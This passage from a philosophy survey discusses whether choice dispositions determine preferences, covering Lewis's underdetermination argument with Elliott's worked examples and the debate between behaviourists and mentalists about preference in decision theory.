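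No evidence would make the agent choose between "A or C" and B. If they learned nothing, they would still have A as an option and would take it. If they learned that A was false, "A or C" would leave only C. An interpreter who uses option-counterfactual choices can instead stipulate that "A or C" and B are the only options. This stipulation makes such choices look so informative, but, as Elliott argues, it also gives the agent new beliefs, and with them perhaps new preferences.

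### Lewis's underdetermination argument

Lewis had already argued that evidence and behaviour do not determine what an agent believes and desires. He was responding to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued that countless interpretations of a language would make the same theory true. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker regards this reply as Lewis's most detailed treatment of the problem.

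Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if the agent has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Any ordinary world is equivalent to worlds in which everything she never observes is horrible. Whether an interpretation fits depends only on the total credence it gives to each group of equivalent worlds and on that group's expected value. So an interpreter can swap the credences and values of two equivalent worlds without affecting the fit.

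Suppose an old neighbour of Ruth's emigrates and she never hears of him again. Three worlds are alike in everything she experiences and does, and differ only in whether he has a short, medium or long life. Elliott gives numbers for three interpretations, which we can call kind, spiteful and cold. Each row lists the figures for the short, medium and long life, in that order.

| Interpretation | Credences | Values | Sum of credence × value |
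|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3, 6, 9 | 0.3 + 1.2 + 2.7 = 4.2 |
| Spiteful | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 9, 6, 3 | 2.7 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 4.2 |
| Cold | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 7, 7, 5 | 2.1 + 2.1 + 0 = 4.2 |

The total credence is 0.6 in each case, so the expected value of the group is 4.2 / 0.6 = 7. The kind Ruth hopes her neighbour will live long and thinks he probably will. The spiteful Ruth hopes he will die young and thinks he probably will. The cold Ruth is certain he won't live long, and would like it less if he did.

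Ruth does the same thing in all three worlds, so each of her options includes either all of them or none. Likewise, any evidence she could receive either excludes all three or leaves all three open. If it leaves them open, conditionalising multiplies their credences by the same number, so their average value remains 7. Her options therefore have the same expected values on all three interpretations, whatever evidence she receives, and she would behave the same way on each. But her preferences differ, since she prefers that her neighbour have a long life on the kind interpretation and a short one on the other two.

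In the Imperfect Cognitions interview *The Nature of Representation* (2015), the philosopher Robbie Williams describes the general worry that "wild and crazy" interpretations may make as much sense of someone's actions, given her evidence, as sensible ones do. Lewis's argument works only if she has attitudes about some things that affect neither her evidence nor her behaviour. This is hard to deny, since people care what happens after their deaths. Elliott's four-option example adds to the argument by showing that even preferences between things the agent can choose may remain undetermined.

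An interpreter could try to separate the three Ruths by supposing that her beliefs and values are distinct brain states and asking how each would combine with others. Kind credences with cold values give an expected value of 6, while cold credences with kind values give 4.5. A real change of values could therefore produce different behaviour in each case, so Elliott accepts that this might distinguish kind from cold. But kind credences with spiteful values give 5, and so do spiteful credences with kind values. More generally, he finds that recombination can't separate interpretations that differ only by exchanging equivalent worlds. Lewis himself doubted that we can learn much from common sense about how a whole system of beliefs and desires divides into parts.

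The argument also assumes that the agent's basic values never change. Random changes would leave the interpreter with even less evidence, but changes that depended on her beliefs might help him. Suppose people come to care more about a friend the longer they believe that friend to be loyal. Two interpretations that differ on whether Ruth thinks Naomi is loyal might explain her present behaviour equally well, yet predict different behaviour in ten years. Elliott suspects that people's values don't change systematically enough for this to rule out all the rival interpretations. That is plausible for the emigrated neighbour, but less obviously so for people Ruth sees every day.

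### Why the representation theorems still hold

Lewis's argument is compatible with the representation theorems because they start from a preference ranking, whereas Lewis starts from evidence and behaviour. If someone told the interpreter how Ruth ranks her neighbour's possible lives, he could reject the spiteful interpretation immediately. But her behaviour under different evidence doesn't give him that ranking, so he can't apply the theorems.

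Elliott considers two other ways to reconcile the results and finds both too narrow. The first is that Lewis's argument uses Jeffrey's decision theory, in which many credences and values fit a single ranking anyway. But Williams has given a similar argument using causal decision theory, and Elliott has given one using theories like Savage's. The second is that Lewis may have distrusted Savage's assumption that every function from states to consequences is an act. But that assumption is plausible for an agent who cares about very few things, and the underdetermination argument seems to apply to her too.

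Even a complete ranking would not settle all of an agent's credences. In his 2017 paper, Elliott points out that Savage's theorem identifies a single probability function only if we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Someone who assumed a different decision rule could represent the same ranking in another way. The theorem also assigns credences only to states and combinations of states, so it doesn't give Ruth's credence that she will go to the Thai restaurant or end up with a superb meal. In *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality* (2015), Elliott concludes that no existing theorem can reduce credences and utilities to facts that don't involve the mind. He still defends using such theorems for the more modest purpose of describing how credences and utilities are connected with preferences.

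### Ruling out unreasonable minds

Lewis's remedy is to restrict the beliefs and desires that an interpreter may attribute to anyone. Among interpretations that fit equally well, he favours those that give the agent attitudes reasonable for someone who had lived her life. If she has lived among liars, the interpreter should expect her to have been deceived, rather than make her beliefs as true as possible.

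The restrictions are of three kinds. Some concern basic desires. Lewis, for example, thought it unintelligible that someone should crave a saucer of mud for its own sake. Others concern what people find plausible before they have any evidence, and exclude an agent who expects, for no reason, that the future will be unlike the past. The rest concern the contents of attitudes. Philosophers call something grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. We should interpret people as believing that emeralds are green, not grue. Nor should we attribute to anyone a basic desire to live a long life if born on any day but Monday, and to live an even number of weeks if born on a Monday.

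An agent's behaviour can override these presumptions. Lewis's example is "quadding", which is like adding except that the answer is always 5 when any of the numbers is above a certain limit. When someone works through ordinary sums, adding and quadding both fit what she does, and she counts as adding by default. But if she decides to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow, and says so to herself, the interpretation that she intends to quadd fits better.

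The presumptions also help with options that depend on beliefs. Williams described an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does. Any behaviour is compatible with interpreting an agent this way, since her only option is trivially her best. Elliott replies that nobody with reasonable initial beliefs and an ordinary life would come to believe this. The interpreter can therefore reject option-fatalism without knowing the agent's options in advance, provided that he works them out together with her beliefs and desires.

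Lewis meant these principles to be part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, not an empirical claim that people are usually reasonable. Elliott compares them to choosing a zero point and a unit for temperature, which selects one scale from the many that would record the same facts. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the theory look a little better than it is, because Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures, whereas the kind and spiteful interpretations differ on whether Ruth wishes her neighbour dead.

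If Lewis is right, however, his argument does not refute the claim that dispositions determine preferences. On his view, anyone whose dispositions fit both interpretations would count as kind, so the kind and spiteful Ruths could not have the same dispositions.

Elliott notes that Lewis said little about the restrictions this remedy depends on, and gave hardly any argument that they would leave few enough interpretations. They might also select the wrong one. Lewis held that reasonable contents involve fairly natural properties, such as being green. In *Eligibility and inscrutability*, Williams (2007) argues that if the world is complex enough and our language simple enough, a preference for natural properties could make our words refer determinately to the wrong things. Elliott regards naturalness as only one restriction among several, so an interpreter could give it less weight, but the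 other restrictions would then have to rule out more interpretations.

Excluding unreasonable interpretations may also leave more than one that is reasonable. Suppose an even-handed Ruth gives a credence of 0.2 to each of her neighbour's possible lives, and values a short life at 4, a medium one at 7 and a long one at 10. The expected value of the group is again 7, so she would behave exactly like the kind Ruth. She wishes her neighbour well, and having no view about how long he will live is at least as reasonable as expecting him to live long. But the two Ruths have different preferences. The kind Ruth prefers "a short or a long life", which she values at 7.5, to a medium life, which she values at 6, whereas the even-handed Ruth values both at 7 and is indifferent.

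Lewis usually held that when several interpretations are equally good, it is indeterminate which of them is true. Determination would then still hold, because there would be no fact about Ruth's preference that her dispositions did not determine. This is easy to accept about the prospects of a neighbour she will never hear from again, but much harder to accept about cycling and the metro. If two reasonable commuters would behave alike whatever they might see or hear, Lewis's principles of fit and reasonableness might leave it indeterminate which of them prefers to cycle, even though each has a definite opinion when she looks at the sky.

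## Whether preferences can be defined as choice dispositions

Someone who still holds that option-counterfactual choices determine preferences can reply that the two commuters have no preferences beyond what they would choose. This reply relies on behaviourism about preference, the view that preferences are nothing but choice dispositions. If behaviourism is true, choices determine preferences by definition, whatever Ruth thinks when she looks at the sky. Mentalists hold instead that preferences are states of mind that lead to choices.

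Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends behaviourism about the preferences in decision theory. She defines these preferences in terms of hypothetical as well as actual choices. We need the version of this view on which Ruth's preference ranking is identical to her counterfactual choice ranking.

### Which conditions the definition removes

The derivation relied on five conditions, and the definition makes three of them unnecessary. Condition 3 was that Ruth's preferences would stay the same if her menu shrank. But if her preference between two options *is* what she would choose from the pair, there is no separate ranking for the smaller menu to change. Condition 4 was that she would choose what she prefers, which is now true by definition. Condition 5 was that we can tell ties and gaps from strict preference. Under the definition, she is indifferent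 if she would be disposed to choose either option, and her ranking has no gaps.

Some of the resulting preferences are strange. On the morning when the roads are open, Ruth thinks cycling would be better than the metro, but by this definition she prefers the metro, because she would take it if the roads were closed. A behaviourist can accept this if "preference" is a technical term. Someone who holds a heavy box still for an hour does no work in the physicist's sense, and that is no objection to the physicist's definition. But physicists can say what their definition is for, and a behaviourist has to do the same.

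He could avoid the strange result by appealing to dispositions that disappear when tested, but condition 3 would then be as much of a problem as before.

Condition 1, that it is settled what the options are, still applies. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, points out that what counts as choosing an option is also unclear. In his example, Eve likes Aerosmith better than Beyoncé but wanders into a café playing Beyoncé when she could have gone to one playing Aerosmith. She chose Beyoncé if choosing is just moving her body in a way that has a certain result, but not if she also has to know what the result will be. The second reading gives more sensible preferences, but it makes them depend on what Eve knows and intends, which a radical interpreter can't take for granted.

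Thoma's limited mentalism says that we should describe options consistently with the agent's beliefs. It also says that we should include a feature in an option's description whenever the agent would choose differently if she believed the feature was absent. Beck objects that these are simply the features that her motives respond to, so the list of options already contains information about her preferences. This objection seems a little hasty, because we can often find such features by changing them one at a time and watching what she does, without taking any view about her motives.

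Condition 2 also remains. If no possible menu consists of just x and y, then by definition the agent has no preference between them. This affects the impossible acts in Savage's theory and polite Erna's preference for leaving a fruit behind. A behaviourist must either deny that Erna has this preference or infer it from her other choices by transitivity.

Defining preferences as choice dispositions doesn't guarantee that they are transitive. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, is willing to give up transitivity. She treats a preference as a simple rule of behaviour that leads to the same choice whenever a type of context recurs, and doubts that rationality obviously requires more. Her account suits some explanations of behaviour, but most representation theorems require a transitive ranking.

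### Reasons to leave psychology out

The best-known recent defence of behaviourism among economists is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, regards them as typical of economists who want to keep psychology out of economics and have little interest in reviving behaviourism as a theory of the mind.

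Thoma gives a reason for keeping psychology out of the definition. People choose from habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Decision theory can describe the results of all of them if the choices are consistent. Researchers have also applied it successfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preferences are only patterns in choice, we can use the same theory for every consistent chooser without knowing what produces those patterns.

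One of Guala's examples shows that we may need such a black box even to describe a single person's choices. Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time he had a gut feeling, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and the third time he refused out of habit. We can still correctly say that he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

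Beck replies that mentalists can use black boxes too. Many of them are functionalists, who identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects. A functionalist can attribute a preference to Tony without saying which process is responsible, and can agree that economics is a separate subject from neuroscience. Beck seems right that the wish for a general theory does not favour behaviourism over this kind of mentalism.

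Thoma's other argument is about how finely decision theorists describe options. In an example that Beck quotes, someone drinks coffee one day because she prefers its taste to that of tea. The next day she drinks tea, because she has an important meeting and expects tea to make her less nervous. To fit both choices to one ranking, we have to distinguish coffee on an ordinary day from coffee before a meeting, and do the same for tea. But we would ordinarily explain her behaviour by saying only that she likes the taste of coffee and wants to stay calm.

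If the detailed ranking describes her mind, she must have an attitude specifically about drinking coffee on days without important meetings. Thoma thinks there is little evidence that people form such attitudes. On an ordinary day, the person choosing may not think about meetings at all. But she would still choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. Thoma therefore treats the ranking as a summary of those choices, which can help us infer the simpler desires that explain them.

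Beck answers that her preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on some days and tea on others, including the parts that are unconscious or inactive today. This is plausible, because we attribute other attitudes in the same way. For example, most people believe that giraffes don't wear shoes, though they have never thought about it.

Thoma anticipates this reply and objects that positing such a mechanism explains nothing that the pattern of choices doesn't. Beck disagrees. Suppose we observe the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea adequately summarises her observed choices, but it is wrong as a description of the mechanism because it rules out her sensitivity to meetings. This is a good objection to identifying preferences with observed choices, but it doesn't affect the hypothetical version of behaviourism,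 on which that utility function is also wrong because she *would* choose tea before a meeting.

### What else a preference could be

Hausman understands a preference as a total comparative evaluation. Ruth prefers cycling to the metro if she judges it better after considering everything relevant to her choice. On this view, Ruth and Naomi have opposite preferences this morning, as they would say themselves.

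Beck notes that Hausman's view leaves almost no room for choosing against one's preference, at least for an agent whose beliefs are true. Condition 4 is therefore nearly true by definition for Hausman as well. But condition 3 is not, since Ruth evaluates her options with her current beliefs and would evaluate them differently if she heard that the roads were closed. So Hausman and the behaviourist disagree mainly about whether Ruth now has a preference that could differ from the one she would act on with a smaller menu.

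Dietrich and List defended functionalism about preferences in another 2016 paper. In a passage that Guala quotes, they define beliefs as states that represent the world for an agent, and preferences as states that motivate her actions. On this view, economists who explain behaviour by preferences have always been talking about mental states. Guala finds this argument too easy, because economists are mainly arguing about whether they should study how people make decisions. He adds that the original point of functionalism was that we can understand a mind without looking at its workings.

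Clarke presents functionalists with a dilemma. Suppose a functionalist claims that growing up with Thai food gives people a high utility for it, and that this utility leads them to Thai restaurants. A behaviourist claims only that people who grow up with Thai food go to Thai restaurants. Both agree that upbringing can affect choices only through brain states. The behaviourist could therefore group together all the brain states this upbringing produces, however little they have in common, and call the group "a high utility for Thai food". The functionalist's claim then follows from the behaviourist's.

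The functionalist can object that not every collection of brain states is a real psychological state. Similarly, being solid is a real state of a substance, but being either a red solid or a blue liquid hardly seems to be one. The functionalist then has to say which collections are real psychological states. He could require that all the brain states be in one region of the brain, but this is the kind of risky claim about anatomy that functionalists wanted to avoid.

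Clarke thinks functionalists face a problem even under the modest requirement that a utility is real only if it could have had a different value. They must then accept that some possible intervention would make a shopper rank 100 apples first, followed by two, three, none, one and 99. Clarke doubts that anyone's choices are that malleable.

This argument brings functionalists and behaviourists closer together, but it doesn't help someone who relies on option-counterfactual choices. The dispositions that remain in Clarke's argument include what people would choose after a different upbringing or with different information. Ruth and Naomi, who would make the same choice from every menu, can still differ in what they would do after a forecast, so a functionalism that reduced to these wider dispositions could still distinguish them.

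Guala's belief-dependent dispositions are an alternative to both behaviourism and mentalism, because their causes need not be psychological. Suppose someone is choosing between three cars, and picks from each pair the one that is better in two out of three respects. Her choices may form a cycle, because she is using a shortcut to save effort. The choices of a hiring committee can form the same cycle:

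| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Two | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Three | Jones | Brown | Smith |

If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one, even though no member has a cyclic ranking. The university would have to change its voting rules to remove the cycle, whereas the car buyer would have to think harder.

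The example is good evidence that economists apply the word "preference" to things other than states of an individual mind. But Guala's view does not support the claim that option-counterfactual choices determine preferences. The dispositions in his account depend on belief, so to learn what Ruth prefers we would have to know what she would choose with different beliefs as well as from different menus.

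### Whether a pattern of choice can explain a choice

People often explain a choice by citing a preference. For example, we say that Ruth went to the Thai restaurant because she prefers Thai food. Many philosophers object that behaviourists can't say this. If her preference just is her choosing Thai food, the explanation amounts to "she chose it because she chose it", and nothing causes itself. Ken Binmore, an economist who defends revealed preference theory, accepts that preferences don't explain choices. According to Vredenburgh, he holds that we attribute a preference to someone because of what she chooses, and that explaining the choice by the preference is a fallacy.

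The objection refutes the view that a preference is a particular choice. It is weaker against the view that a preference is a disposition to choose, because Ruth is disposed to choose Thai food before she leaves home and would be even if she stayed in. The remaining worry is that explaining a choice by a disposition to make it is empty. Guala recalls Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But even the doctor's explanation is slightly informative, since it implies that the patient didn't fall asleep by coincidence and that another dose would probably have the same effect.

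Vredenburgh replies to the objection with a counterfactual account of causation, on which X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention that changes X, while holding other things fixed, would also change Y. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two groups live on a grid. A resident stays where she is if the share of her neighbours from her own group reaches a threshold. Otherwise she moves to the nearest empty square where it does. With a threshold of 0.4, someone with three neighbours out of eight from her own group will move, but with a threshold of 0.3 she will stay. When the groups are about the same size, thresholds below a third produce a random pattern, and higher ones produce segregation.

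The threshold describes only what residents are disposed to do. Some may be racist, while others may like a mixed neighbourhood as long as they aren't too isolated in it. Changing the threshold changes where people live, so on the counterfactual account their dispositions are among the causes. Vredenburgh argues that the dispositions can explain segregation better than the residents' motives, because the explanation would still hold if the motives changed and the dispositions didn't.

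Beck argues that behaviourists can't use this account of causation so easily. Suppose someone would choose coffee over tea, and would also choose a coin toss to win coffee over a coin toss to win tea. Some economists treat one of these preferences as determining the other. If preferences are choices, we would have to test this by changing her first choice and nothing else, perhaps by pushing her hand towards the tea. But whatever produces her choices would be unaffected, so she would still choose the coin toss for coffee. Her first choice therefore did not cause her second, and both had a common cause.

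This is convincing about individual choices, but Vredenburgh proposes interventions on dispositions. She suggests, for example, that we could reward residents until their thresholds changed, or give them a new belief or desire. Such interventions work by changing people's minds. If they are the only ones available, it is hard to say how the behaviourist's dispositions differ from a functionalist's mental states, a question Beck also raises.

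Vredenburgh answers that some dispositions don't belong to the agent alone. She borrows an example from Herbert Simon, in which an ant's path home across a beach is complicated because the beach's surface is. Similarly, a firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit to survive, whatever its managers are like. Explanations of this kind are good when the surroundings leave little room for choice. They are much less useful for Ruth's evening, when she has a hundred options and not much to decide between them except what she wants. Vredenburgh grants that information about someone's psychology often explains a single choice better.

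A behaviourist might instead reinterpret every claim about a preference as a claim about what the agent does in a certain context. Beck tests this with another of Guala's examples. Tony regrets that there will be no neighbourhood Christmas fair, but he doesn't give money for it because he expects nobody else to. Vince doesn't give because he hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can say that Tony would contribute in a context where he expected others to, whereas Vince never would. But Tony's expectations are states of mind, so this context is partly psychological. Beck adds that the behaviourist has no simple explanation of why Tony's regret is evidence about what he would do. The behaviourist may have noticed that people who express regret usually contribute once others do. A mentalist can explain this pattern by saying that these people wanted the fair all along.

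### Beliefs and desires from a representation theorem

If radical interpreters define preferences as choice dispositions, they get a ranking, but it may not satisfy the conditions of a representation theorem. For example, suppose that on some mornings Ruth's car is being repaired and she can commute by taxi, which is worth 5 to her in any weather. Taxis run only when the roads are open, and her other values and credences are unchanged.

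| Menu | Credence in fine weather | Cycling | Taxi | Metro | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling or taxi | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | | Cycling |
| Taxi or metro | 0.6 | | 5 | 4 | Taxi |
| Cycling or metro | 0.2 | 2 | | 4 | Metro |

Under this definition, Ruth prefers cycling to the taxi, the taxi to the metro and the metro to cycling, although she maximises expected utility every morning and her values never change. Representation theorems that require transitivity don't apply to this cyclic ranking, so the interpreter can't use them to find her credences. The definition made condition 3 unnecessary for inferring preferences from choices, but the interpreter now needs something like it to infer beliefs from preferences.

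Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, treat preferences as encoding dispositions to behave, and argue that even when the axioms hold, no representation theorem can establish what credences and utilities are. A theorem shows only that we can represent someone *as if* she had certain credences and utilities, just as we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. In their example, Sherlock Holmes receives a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now thinks that a certain act would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants to endanger her, yet he still prefers the act that keeps her safe. The theorem would assign him his old credences and utilities, which no longer describe his mind.

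One might doubt that such a Holmes is possible, since beliefs and desires with so little influence on his preferences may not be beliefs and desires at all. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection needs an extra assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem does not provide. They then consider several candidates for that assumption.

The evidence is against the simplest view, that real people satisfy the axioms and have the credences and utilities that the theorem assigns them. People's choices violate the axioms in the experiments of Allais and of Lichtenstein and Slovic, and ordinary shopping is also evidence against the view. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, although they would save $10 either way. We could say that they enjoy a bargain more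 when the saving is a large share of the price, but if we put every such habit and bias into their utilities, utility is no longer what we ordinarily mean by desire.

A weaker assumption is that the theorem describes people approximately. Meacham and Weisberg object that rival theories, such as later versions of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, give better approximations, and that a rough description can't serve as the exact definition interpreters wanted. Or one could claim only that the theorem *would* describe our beliefs and desires if our preferences satisfied the axioms. Nobody has evidence about people so unlike us, and even if the claim is true, we can't learn our own credences from it.

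The behaviourist might stipulate that "credence" and "utility" are just names for the numbers that the theorem provides. No evidence can conflict with this stipulation, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that it leaves people who violate the axioms with no credences or utilities. Everyone else maximises expected utility by definition, so there would be no point in advising them to do so. An economist who wants only a compact description of consistent choices might not mind, but a radical interpreter who is trying to find out what Ruth believes about the weather would.

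Meacham and Weisberg also show how many other sets of numbers fit the same preferences. Suppose we replace each credence p below 1 with

f(p) = 1 / (1 − p) − 2.

We can rescale an agent's credences so that 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.75 becomes 2. The new numbers are not probabilities, but they rank propositions in the same order, so they fit the same choices between bets if we also change the agent's decision rule. We can use a theorem to select the probabilities only if we assume that the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities.

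Meacham and Weisberg think these objections apply in much the same way to mentalists, who take preferences to be mental states, as to behaviourists. But a mentalist can treat preferences as one source of evidence about belief among several, since beliefs are also connected with perception, memory, fear and anger. A behaviourist who uses the theorem to define belief and desire has no evidence other than preferences.

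### Predicting choices from new menus

Economists may be content to leave the study of beliefs and desires to others if they can still use a utility function to predict choices from new menus.

Behaviourism does not justify predicting some of a person's choices from others. If Ruth chooses Thai food over Italian and Italian food over cooking, then by the behaviourist definition she has two preferences. Whether she would choose Thai food over cooking is a separate fact about her, and we can predict it from the other two only if we also assume that her choices are transitive. That assumption fails for her choices of transport, since she takes the metro over cycling and a taxi over the metro, but would cycle rather than take a taxi. Someone who had seen only the first two of these choices and assumed transitivity would wrongly expect her to choose a taxi over cycling.

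A mentalist can explain why extrapolation often works, since the same evaluation of Thai food may produce many different choices. He can also expect extrapolation to fail when something that affects the evaluation has changed, such as Ruth's beliefs about the weather. A behaviourist can only point out that similar patterns have held before, but this is often enough in practice. To forecast a shop's apple sales next week, both would probably fit the same utility function to the same data and get the same number.

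The difference matters more when an option is new. Suppose a Vietnamese restaurant opens near Ruth's home. A record of her choices between the Thai restaurant, the Italian one and cooking contains nothing about it. Vredenburgh concedes that explanations that cite someone's reasons can extend to new options, while those that cite revealed preferences can't. If we know that Ruth goes to the Thai place because she likes spicy food and short walks, we can predict that she will try the new restaurant.

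A behaviourist can partly work out what Ruth would choose by describing restaurants in terms of price, spiciness and distance, and estimating how each affects her choices. But he has to decide which properties to include, and many different estimates will fit a record of only three restaurants. The quickest way to choose between them would be to ask Ruth why she likes the Thai restaurant, which the definition allows. As Clarke notes, psychological evidence can help to test a claim about what someone would choose from each menu, even if the claim itself implies little about her psychology.
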